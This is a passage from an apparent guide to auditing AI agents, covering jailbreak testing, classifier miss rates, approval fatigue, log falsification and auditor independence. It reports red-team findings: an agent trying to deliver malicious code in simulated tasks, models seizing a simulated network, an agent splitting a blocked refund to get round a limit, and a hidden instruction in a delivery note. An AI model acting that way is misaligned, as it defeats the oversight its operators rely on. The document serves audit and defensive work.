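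Similar test cases also weaken the bound. If the 48 attacks were 12 variations on each of four techniques, and the firewall treated all variations of a technique alike, the test would contain only four independent results and the upper bound would be 53%.

A real attacker chooses each attempt based on what happened in earlier ones, rather than at random. If a firewall's true miss rate is 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked, and the firewall may miss that attack nearly every time.

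For this reason, measuring how much effort a bypass takes is often more informative. In December 2025 the UK government announced AISI's first report on trends in advanced AI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system to some degree. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. An auditor can treat this as progress without assuming the safeguards are secure. The time needed depends on the testers' skill and tools, so it can fall again. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

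Thorough testing also takes several rounds. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, attacked successive versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic changed the classifiers' architecture and filters in response. Each change improves the product but makes the previous test results out of date. Attacks that led to a fix also become poor test cases because the developer has seen them, so the auditor should hold some attacks back. She might spend two days trying to get a test customer's address past the email classifier. Her report would give the time to the first success, what she knew about the classifier and whether she could see its decisions.

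### Which guardrails were switched on

In February 2025, AISI also published core principles for testing safeguards against misuse. It followed them in May with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. An operator can rely on such an argument only if its own safeguards are the ones the testers faced.

Souly and colleagues tested Astra on 100 scenarios, running each five times. Other language models simulated every tool's response, so nothing could reach a real system. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. They had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally try to block this behaviour, to see what the model would do without them. They think the classifiers would probably have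 stopped much of it.

So 29% isn't an estimate for the product that OpenAI sells. It isn't evidence that the product is safe either, since the test never ran with the classifiers on. The two are connected by

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{agent attempts it}) \times P(\text{guardrail misses it} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

If the classifiers missed 5% of these attempts, about 1.5% of runs would end in an attack. The 5% is invented, and a real figure would have to come from attempts like Astra's. A classifier's average miss rate on other material may be much lower, and the model and the classifier may fail on the same cases. A blocked agent may also try again, which would raise the rate per run.

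Whether one model looks safer than another can depend on which behavior a test measures. In a post about Astra's release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its own tests of attempts to extract forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was the more dangerous model in AISI's test, which measured whether it oversteps while doing a task it was properly given. A buyer worried about overstepping therefore can't rely on a score for refusing harmful requests.

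The Astra rates may also be too high, because Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. It might behave better when it believes the targets are real. The rates may instead be too low, because some runs stopped only when they had used up their budget, and longer runs might have produced more attacks.

Auditors need to read later AISI tests with the same care. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used another 100 simulated scenarios, again with the classifiers off for every model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December exercise in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had automated protection but no staff to respond to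 alarms. A router misconfiguration also made the start easier than AISI had intended. Auditors have to note the settings of both the agent and the network in such a test.

### People as a guardrail

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This is discouraging because human approval appears to be the strongest guardrail, since a person can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for. But the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 99% of the requests were harmless, someone who approved 97% would be stricter than necessary.

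In an Anthropic experiment summarised by the software vendor Hyrax, 1,053 paid testers each received a dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't change with session length.

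Anthropic published these figures while making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to want this result. Paid testers may also care less about a test project than engineers do about their own systems. But neither concern easily explains the decline within a session, which is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it.

Smaller studies suggest why it happens. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 users of AI agents and found that 3 read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and their files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the information needed to decide. For example, it might show a command to run a script, but not what the script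 would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw, one-line command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

If staff approve everything as a matter of form, the agent has more freedom in practice than its configuration suggests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point and lists evidence that an auditor can collect:

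- how long approvers take, and how often they edit or reject a request;
- what the screen shows about the resource and the consequences;
- how well a sample of approvals stands up to review;
- how often approvers catch planted requests that contain a material error, with the action blocked before it can take effect.

The planted requests are the most useful item because only they measure misses directly. In the shop, the auditor could add 40 faulty refund requests to the real queue over a month, some for the wrong order and some for the wrong amount, with payment disabled for each. If staff stopped 6 of them, approval would be catching about 15% of such errors, too few for the shop to describe it as the control that prevents wrong refunds. The requests have to arrive at the normal pace and at all hours, since ten in one morning would put staff on guard. The auditor should agree on the test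 with the shop's management, but not with the approvers.

Showing the approver more detail may help. From `issue_refund(1043, 150)` alone, the approver can't tell that order 1043 belongs to someone else, but the customer's name, the buyer's name and the price would make the error visible. Fewer requests may help too. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work, but only 3% of individual prompts, though they may reject a plan because they'd prefer another one, not because it is dangerous. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated tired approvers and found that cutting the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

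Replacing people with a classifier brings back the question of which cases the test used. For Claude Code's auto mode, the published miss rates range from 11% to 81%:

| Cases | Misses |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its task, in Anthropic's own tests | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration requests, in an independent test | 81% |

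The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports the 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and notes Anthropic's warning that auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The 81% comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. It was that high partly because the agent could make some risky changes by editing files, and those edits never reached the classifier. Training the classifier better wouldn't fix this. The tests may also have used different versions of auto mode, so differences between the test cases may not explain the whole range.

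### Checking that the guardrail kept working

All these tests check a guardrail on the day of the test, so they don't establish its operating effectiveness over a period. The Hold rule had nothing to stop in March, so the auditor has to either choose a period with larger refunds or report that the records contain no case where the rule should have acted.

Sampling saves little when a program can check every case. For example, a program can list all refunds above $100 in the payment ledger and look for an earlier approval of each, although this doesn't show that a member of staff really gave the approval. Sampling is useful when someone has to read the cases. The email classifier's misses are among the emails it allowed, so the auditor reads some of those. If the agent sent 4,000 emails and she finds no leak in 299 chosen at random, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 40 of the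 4,000 contained one. The calculation is the same as for Aegis, but its conditions hold here because the sample is random and comes from the traffic she wants to describe. The result applies only to that period, and only if she recognises a leak when she reads one.

A random sample can miss a brief failure. Of the 2,000 runs in March, 90 used the old approval rule, and a sample of 25 would include none of those 90 about 31% of the time. The auditor should therefore add runs from just before and after each change to the harness, the rules or the model.

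A classifier that blocked nothing all month may have had nothing to block, or may not have been running. The shop can check by sending it a known bad email every week. The shop should vary the text, or it will learn only that the classifier recognises that one email. The auditor also looks at what the agent did after each block. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it carry on using another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A blocked refund of $150 followed by two of $75 in the shop's records would be the same problem.

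### Fixed workflows or agents that choose

Some writers think most of this testing treats a symptom of letting agents choose their own tools. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, criticises an unnamed security vendor for claiming that an agent "doesn't have a fixed set of behaviors" and decides at run time which tools to use. In the blog's view, agents in most settings should have fixed behaviours, which means that people define the workflows in advance and ordinary code controls which tools and outside services the agent can call. A model's responses are probabilistic, so if they determine which tool runs, a wrong call will eventually happen, and small surprises can add up to a large failure. The blog compares limits set in code to the control systems of modern aircraft, which limit how steeply a pilot can climb or bank.

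Those who favour behavioural testing reply that static checks miss what is distinctive about these systems. The vendor Replicant's *Why SOC 2 isn't enough for AI security* argues that fixed checklists of controls are poorly suited to machine learning, and that testers should attack the system creatively. It also argues that models and attacks change so fast that a yearly audit is out of date by the time it's finished. This is partly a sales argument, but the earlier tests of models in different harnesses support its main point, because nobody could have predicted those results by reading the configuration.

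Much of the disagreement is about how much of a policy can be decided by code. Code can check whether a refund exceeds $100 and whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer. It can't decide whether a complaint about a "slightly wrong" shade of blue deserves a refund, or reliably detect a promise hidden in a polite email. If the shop fixed every step in advance, the model would only word the replies. That would prevent many failures, but the agent could no longer handle complaints that nobody planned for, which is the reason for using one.

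The vendor's premise doesn't rule out fixed limits, because an agent can choose among tools at run time while code limits what each tool will do. An operator can list in advance what it will allow, and that list stays valid even when the agent tries something nobody predicted. In AISI's December exercise, for example, the models designed experiments and built their own tools, which none of its earlier exercises had prompted. An article published by ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, likewise recommends checking every tool call against policy at run time, so that a misbehaving agent can't cause serious harm. In IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, Arnav Garg of the security company Rubrik makes a similar point about two recent failures, including one in which an agent erased an entire environment. He attributes them to faults in the tools, the configuration and the network, where guardrails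 on the conversation wouldn't have helped.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares commercial agents with the research literature and finds that most of these agents rely on the user or a model reviewer, although researchers have proposed many systems that enforce permissions with fixed rules. Auditors will therefore have to do a good deal of behavioural testing, even if fixed rules would be better.

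The legal blog is right about limits that code can express. For each clause of the refund policy, the auditor can ask whether code could decide it. If it could, but the shop relies on a prompt instead, the design is weak even if the agent passes 299 tests in a row. Clauses that need judgement require behavioural tests and a measured error rate. Code needs testing too, since the rule that overlooks two $75 refunds on one order is itself code.

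## Checking claims against records of what the agent did

By this point the auditor knows which configuration ran, what its credentials allowed and how its guardrails respond to attack. She still can't tell whether staff approved every large refund in March, because the settings only limit what the refund agent can do. Under the same settings, it could have issued 600 small refunds or six large ones, depending on the customers' messages and the model's responses. To find out what happened, the auditor has to read the run records and decide how far to trust them.

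### What a record has to contain

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to give and work backwards. A full verdict identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part depends on a different property of the record, which gives five dimensions of auditability:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure | How the refund agent's log could fail |
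|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the needed fields for each | It has every call to `send_email` but no recipients |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, including retries and approvals | It omits the blocked $150 refund that came before two of $75 |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Share of policies that the record can decide | It has no approval times, so approval may have come after payment |
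| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with the whole chain from user to outside service | It names the refund agent but not the fraud agent that asked for the refund |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Four levels, from no protection to signed entries | An engineer can edit it without leaving a trace |

Lifecycle coverage is the easiest to overlook. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from a successful attempt to get around the policy. The team also leaves open how to interpret a log that contains no approval, which could mean that nobody approved the action or that the approval wasn't recorded. Markers for the start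 and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases.

The team's proposition about missing fields makes policy checkability precise. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that policy $\pi$ requires, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps in a run whose entries in the log $L$ could help decide it. If some required field is absent from the entries for all those steps, the policy is undecidable from that log, written $\bot$:

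$$\exists f \in F_\pi \;\; \forall s \in S_\pi : f \notin \hat F(s; L) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(L) = \bot.$$

Here $\hat F(s; L)$ is the set of fields that the log contains for step $s$. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep. The useful part for an auditor is the phrase "all those steps". If the entry for `issue_refund` lacks an amount, the approval request may still contain it, so she should check every relevant step before calling the rule undecidable. She must also apply the proposition to one refund at a time. A missing approval time makes the $100 rule undecidable for a $150 refund, but not for an $80 refund, which needed no approval. The proposition covers only rules that a program could check.

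Lost logs are hard to replace. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote which part. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, correct attribution fell to 22–24%. The method can help assign responsibility, but it can't show whether anyone approved a refund, and the operator has to install it before anything goes wrong.

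### Three verdicts

A claim such as "staff approved every large refund in March" concerns many actions. Once the parties have fixed the policy, scope, records and decision rule, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied.
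- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

When the violation is something missing, such as an approval, the auditor can call the claim contradicted only if the log that should record it is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the approval may have been given and its log entry lost.

The third verdict gives operators with something to hide an incentive to lose records, because they would rather have a claim judged undecidable than contradicted. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate record-keeping finding, and leaves open whether missing records should ever count as a violation. Treating every gap as a violation would punish shops for accidental storage faults, and the verdict would sometimes be false. The bank could instead require the shop by contract to keep its approval records. Losing them would then breach the contract,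 whether or not the shop's claim about the refunds was true.

### One email claim in five states

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with the example of the firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The records were made up for teaching and don't come from a real agent run. Under the firm's policy, every external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues and records separately from the agent. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The auditor can use the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

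| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration only | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree | This email complied |
| C | Another email has a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | March claim contradicted |
| D | For a third email, the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The signed agent log has three emails, the gateway's log has four | Undecidable for the extra email |

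In State A, the auditor can use the tool list to criticise the agent's wide access to email. The settings also include an approval step, but she has no evidence about any email sent in March.

State B adds the records for one email. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three. Because separate systems wrote the entries, the auditor has good reason to accept that this email complied. But the claim covers every such email in March, so she still has to match the records for the others.

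In State C, an email went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation made in the chat window under the user's account, and the gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. The authorization server's log contains no grant for this email. If that log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, this single exception contradicts the claim for the whole month. It doesn't establish that the user was careless or never meant to send the document.

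In State D, the agent's entry has no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Calling this a violation would be a mistake, because that log may have contained the grant.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature, but the gateway delivered one more email from the agent's account than the log contains. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a member of staff may have used the same account. If the gateway's log also recorded which program sent each email, it would probably show whether the agent sent this one. If the agent did, the email violated the policy, because no grant covers it.

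The case shows how to reason from the records, but not how well auditors would do so. Zhao proposes a test in which researchers plant known violations in complete records, delete fields and whole logs, and then count how often auditors reach the right verdict. The researchers would also count false accusations and record how long each check takes.

### Two histories that leave the same log

An audit needs a second record because an agent can leave actions out of its log. For example, an agent might send emails *a* and *b* in March, both with valid grants, and log them. If it also sent email *c* without a grant and didn't log it, the log would be the same as if it had never sent *c*.

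An auditor with only the agent's log reads the same two entries in both cases. If she answers "supported", she is wrong about the second version, and if she answers "contradicted", she is wrong about the first. More generally, let $L(w)$ be the records she reads in history $w$, and let $C(w)$ be whether the claim is true in it. A rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Then for any sound rule,

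$$L(w_1) = L(w_2) \text{ and } C(w_1) \ne C(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the verdict is undecidable.}$$

Even a skilled auditor can't overcome this, because the two logs are identical. But the gateway's log differs between the two histories, because it contains *c* in only one of them.

Zhao proves the result under explicit assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions but never records an action it didn't take.
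- An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records.
- An approval in an independent record under someone's signed-in account really came from that person.
- A complete log contains every event of its kind in the period.

The first of three conditions for a "supported" verdict is that an independent record covers the agent's actions and would reveal any violation. Auditors already run such checks in two directions. Tracing the agent's log entries to the gateway's log tests whether the logged emails were really sent, which auditing standards call occurrence. Tracing the gateway's entries back to the agent's log tests whether any are missing from the agent's log, which the standards call completeness.

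Approval also has to cover the action's arguments, meaning the details that determine its effect. If the record of an approval contains only "refund on order 1043", it would be the same whether the manager approved $15 or $150, so the auditor can't support a claim that she approved $150. The same problem arises if the record includes the amount but only the harness wrote it.

The remaining condition is that the log is complete, which is separate from its integrity. Signatures and similar protections show that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but these checks still pass if an action was never logged.

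These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway log helps little if the agent has a second route to the internet. The conclusions also depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which are generous. In State C, only the agent's own entry links the email to the agent, because people may share its account. If logs can contain invented entries, a staff member could send the email and blame the agent, so the auditor would need the gateway's record of which program sent it before calling the claim contradicted. In the example, the gateway and the authorization server also belong to the same firm as the agent, so a manager with authority over all three teams could undermine their independence.

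### A click is not a grant

When someone clicks "Approve" in the agent's own window, the harness receives the click and writes the entry recording the approval, so a fault in the harness could produce the same entry without a click. A grant, by contrast, comes from an authorization server, which identifies the person and keeps its own record of the decision.

This distinction is now part of a draft standard. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to apply existing login and permission standards to agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the proposal and replaced it in September 2026 with its own draft, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS). Zhao reports that AIMS doesn't accept a click in the agent's interface as permission unless the operator links it to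 a grant that the server issued.

The July text that AIMS replaced, by Kasselman (2026) and five co-authors, describes one way to obtain such a grant. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. The agent pauses and asks the authorization server for permission.
2. The server sends a request to the manager's phone, outside the agent's interface.
3. The manager approves or refuses it in an authenticator app.
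4. If she approves, the server records the grant and gives the agent an access token.
5. The refund service checks the token before it pays.

The agent never handles the manager's password, and the service can refuse to pay without a valid token. So a false "approved" in the agent's log does not move money or create a matching entry on the server.

A grant can still be too vague for an audit. According to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A shop could log every required field and still be unable to show that the manager approved $150 rather than $15. The July text by Kasselman and co-authors describes "transaction tokens", which stop working if someone changes details such as the amount. However, it recommends them for passing requests between the services behind a tool, which isn't the same as recording what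 a person approved. It also says the phone method doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation mid-task, and AIMS keeps the warning that this may need more design work.

AIMS is a draft that nobody has to follow, and it leaves the policy to the operator. The email in State C violated the firm's policy, not AIMS. If the policy had accepted a click in the chat window, the missing grant would not have contradicted the claim. The claim still would not have been supported, because only the agent's side recorded the click.

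One grant can list several documents for one recipient, so staff don't have to approve every action separately. The auditor can still check each email against the list. Zhao prefers such batches partly because constant requests encourage people to approve without looking. But a careless approval of a batch covers more actions, so the limit on what a batch may contain matters more.

### What a hash chain protects

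Many vendors offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, and AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the new entry, $\|$ joins the two pieces of text, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone edits entry 5, its hash changes and so does every later one. But whoever writes the log can edit entry 5 and recompute the rest of the chain. An outsider can detect this only by comparing the chain with a checkpoint, an earlier hash that another party has kept. A signature adds evidence of who supplied the entries.

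Nian and colleagues propose an integrity scale with four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale helps auditors judge whether anyone could have changed a record after it was written. It doesn't measure whether the entries were true, so a harness that signs a false log reaches the top level.

A hash chain can verify even when the log it covers is false or incomplete, so a verified chain can't support a claim that "every action is logged". Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and making aider falsify the log during 28 runs. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28, as it was bound to, because the harness computed its hashes from the false entries.

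The team also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only append-only logs that the software itself wrote, one of them with a checksum. A language model made the judgements, quoting a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the last one partial credit. No person rechecked the judgements on this property. Two people rechecked a sample of the model's other judgements and agreed with 26 of 33, just under the team's 80% minimum. The finding is plausible and easy to check against the quoted code, but it is less certain than if people had done the audit.

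Logs can also be misleading when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that calls were missing from the logs, for this or a similar reason, in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

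Requiring a sound rule would be too strict if entries went missing rarely and at random, since even reasonable assurance accepts a small risk of error. But an auditor can't treat the gaps in SWE-agent's records as random, because the missing replies are the ones its harness refuses. If the refund agent's harness worked the same way, it might refuse a reply containing two $75 refunds and leave no trace that the model had tried to split a payment.

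### How well readers manage with one record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without a second record to compare it with. They used five coding harnesses and 14 short programming tasks. Eight tasks used artificial data to reproduce faults from real incidents, and six came from an existing benchmark. The team did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they tested in only three of the harnesses.

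For the main reading test, the team took 115 records from the Claude runs and made one change in a copy of each. They removed a piece, rewrote one, or added something that never happened. They repaired their method of making changes until another model, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick out the altered copies better than chance. Readers then judged the originals and the copies without seeing them together:

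| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged many more unaltered records. If 100 out of 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag about 85 of them along with 378 unaltered ones, so roughly four in five of its flags would be wrong. Claude would flag 49 altered records and 45 unaltered ones. The changes were chosen carefully, so these detection rates are lower than they would be for clumsy edits. The human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, so professional auditors might do better.

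Omissions were harder still, and neither of the two models that read the aider logs recognised a missing reply. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with an omission unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 honest logs unfaithful. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude noticed all 14 fabricated sentences when asked whether the log was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the fabricated sentence as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who uses a model to summarise runs should therefore ask it explicitly whether the record is reliable, and shouldn't treat a yes as proof.

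Run records are still very useful for diagnosis. The three models named the fault in 74% to 91% of the Claude runs when they had the records, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. But when the models had to label which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, each overstated that share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model may therefore explain an incident correctly but present the agent's account as verified when it has only repeated it.

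### What a second writer adds

Dai and colleagues then kept separate records at two points that a harness can't avoid. A logging program between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply. A monitor in the test environment recorded every program that started and every file that changed. The harness couldn't write to either record.

A program compared the ledger with the harness's log. It counted anything that was in the ledger but missing from the log as an omission, and anything that was only in the log as an invention or a rewrite, unless it was on a list of text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages.

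The strongest test used the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, because the team fixed its rules and exemptions before making the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. In the 84 records that the researchers hadn't altered, it flagged no invented or rewritten text. It flagged omissions in 15 of these records, but only because of the calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. If the 84 records were an independent random sample, the absence of false alarms would put the false-alarm rate below about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

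An earlier test shows how much work it took to reach that zero. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations in records from the DeepSeek runs but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After the team read the records and extended the list of exemptions, the false alarms fell to one. An organization with an unfamiliar log format should expect a similar period of adjustment, and the auditor should look closely at any exemption that someone adds after seeing the results.

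The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to add 100 fabrications that would escape them. The original check missed the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log, because it tested only whether the model had produced that sentence. After the first 50 attempts, a one-line change made the check match ledger entries to log entries one to one, and this version caught all 50 in the second round. The same precaution applies to refunds, where one genuine approval for $150 shouldn't match two payments.

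A harness can pass false information to the model as well as the log. In another test, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failing software test to a pass before it reached either, so the ledger of model traffic also recorded the false result. The environment monitor revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had recorded the testing program's own failure signal. The refund agent's harness could likewise send the model a false report that a payment had failed when it had gone through. The log and the model's messages would then agree, so an auditor would need an outside record, such as the payment provider's ledger, to find the error.

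All these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and one operator ran the tests. The results are good evidence that comparing two records works better than reading one, but they are less informative about agents that run for weeks or share accounts with people.

### Who could keep the second record

Most operators needn't build a ledger from nothing, since other systems already see some of the agent's actions. The shop has several candidates:

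| Writer | What its record could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | Refunds that the harness left out of its log | Whether anyone approved them |
| Authorization server | Who approved what, and when | Refunds made with a key that needs no grant |
| Mail gateway | Recipients and times of delivery | Email by another route, and the sender if people share the account |
| Model's provider | The messages that passed between harness and model | Whether a tool did what the model asked |
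| Separate logging program in the shop | Model traffic, programs started and files changed | Anything the shop removes from the ledger, unless an outsider holds a copy or checkpoint |

The claim determines which of these records the auditor needs. For the claim about large refunds, the payment provider's ledger lists the refunds and the authorization server's log shows the approvals. Records of every conversation would add little. For a claim about what the agent told customers, the mail gateway would need to keep the text of messages as well as their recipients.

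An auditor can check the shop's records against the model provider's copies, which the shop can't rewrite. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched their ledger exactly. Auditors can repeat this check only if the provider keeps the calls and the customer can obtain them, so the shop should arrange both before the audit period begins.

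It also helps if the second writer can stop an action. Zhao suggests having the mail gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. In State C, the gateway would then have held the message, instead of leaving an auditor to find it weeks later. But a fault in the gateway or the authorization server could also stop legitimate email.

### The privacy cost of fuller logs

A full ledger of model traffic contains whatever customers write, including addresses, family disputes and card numbers pasted by mistake. Adding a second writer creates another copy of this material and gives more people access to it. The ledger can also be large. On the GPT-5.5 runs, it had to hold slightly more data than the logs it checked, and Dai and colleagues' storage method made it 2.78 times the size of those logs.

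Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an operator collects, keeps and redacts evidence, not as a sixth dimension. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. For the claim about large refunds, those fields are the order number, the amount, the approver, and the times of approval and payment. The record doesn't need the complaint or the customer's address. The July text by Kasselman and co-authors also recommends logging an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the whole token, because someone who found the whole token in the log might be able to use it.

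Hashes can replace some personal data. In the email case, the gateway's hash of an attachment is enough to check that the approved file was the one delivered, without keeping a second copy of the file. Short values are harder to hide by hashing. A refund of up to $100 has only 10,000 possible amounts in cents, so anyone could hash them all and find the match within seconds. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this, provided the shop stores the key separately from the log and the auditor has some way to use it.

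Redaction also limits what an audit can establish. If the shop deletes all recipient addresses after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in June can't check whether the March emails went to the right customers. The mail gateway could instead compare each recipient address with the buyer's at the time of sending, and store only whether they matched. That would protect customers better, but the auditor would have to trust the comparison and couldn't apply a different reading of the policy later, for example to emails about gifts.

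The times each person takes to approve refunds help show whether approval works, but they also show how fast that person works, so staff have an interest in how these records are handled. An auditor checking whether approvals are careful usually doesn't need names. The shop can replace each name with a stable code and have someone outside the approvers' line of management keep the list matching codes to names.

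## Grading the independence of the auditor

The shop may want to have another AI agent read the run records, since it can read all 2,000 runs from March while a person would read a sample. Rules on auditor independence usually concern money and relationships. A firm that owns shares in the shop, or an employee who reports to the shop's manager, has a reason to be lenient. An auditing agent may have no such ties but still use Model A, as the refund agent does. If a hidden instruction in a delivery note leads the refund agent to treat a refund as needing no approval, it may also mislead the auditing agent when it reads the record, and the two would then agree because they had made the same mistake.

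An auditing agent can depend on the party it audits in other ways. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the agent may run on that party's machines, hold that party's credentials, or take in tool outputs that steer it. They also cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. That finding covers automated tools in general and doesn't show that the audits got worse.

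### Three grades instead of a yes or no

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 on three axes: principal (*P*), substrate (*S*) and evidence (*E*). The principal is the party that controls the auditor. "Substrate" is their word for the technical components that a system's behaviour depends on, including its model, tools, guardrails and hosting.

| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what auditor and agent share | E: who could falsify the evidence undetected |
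|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, host or provider, who can rewrite ordinary logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing a record before anyone signs it and an outsider keeps a checkpoint |
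| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who defeats the hardware that attests the records |

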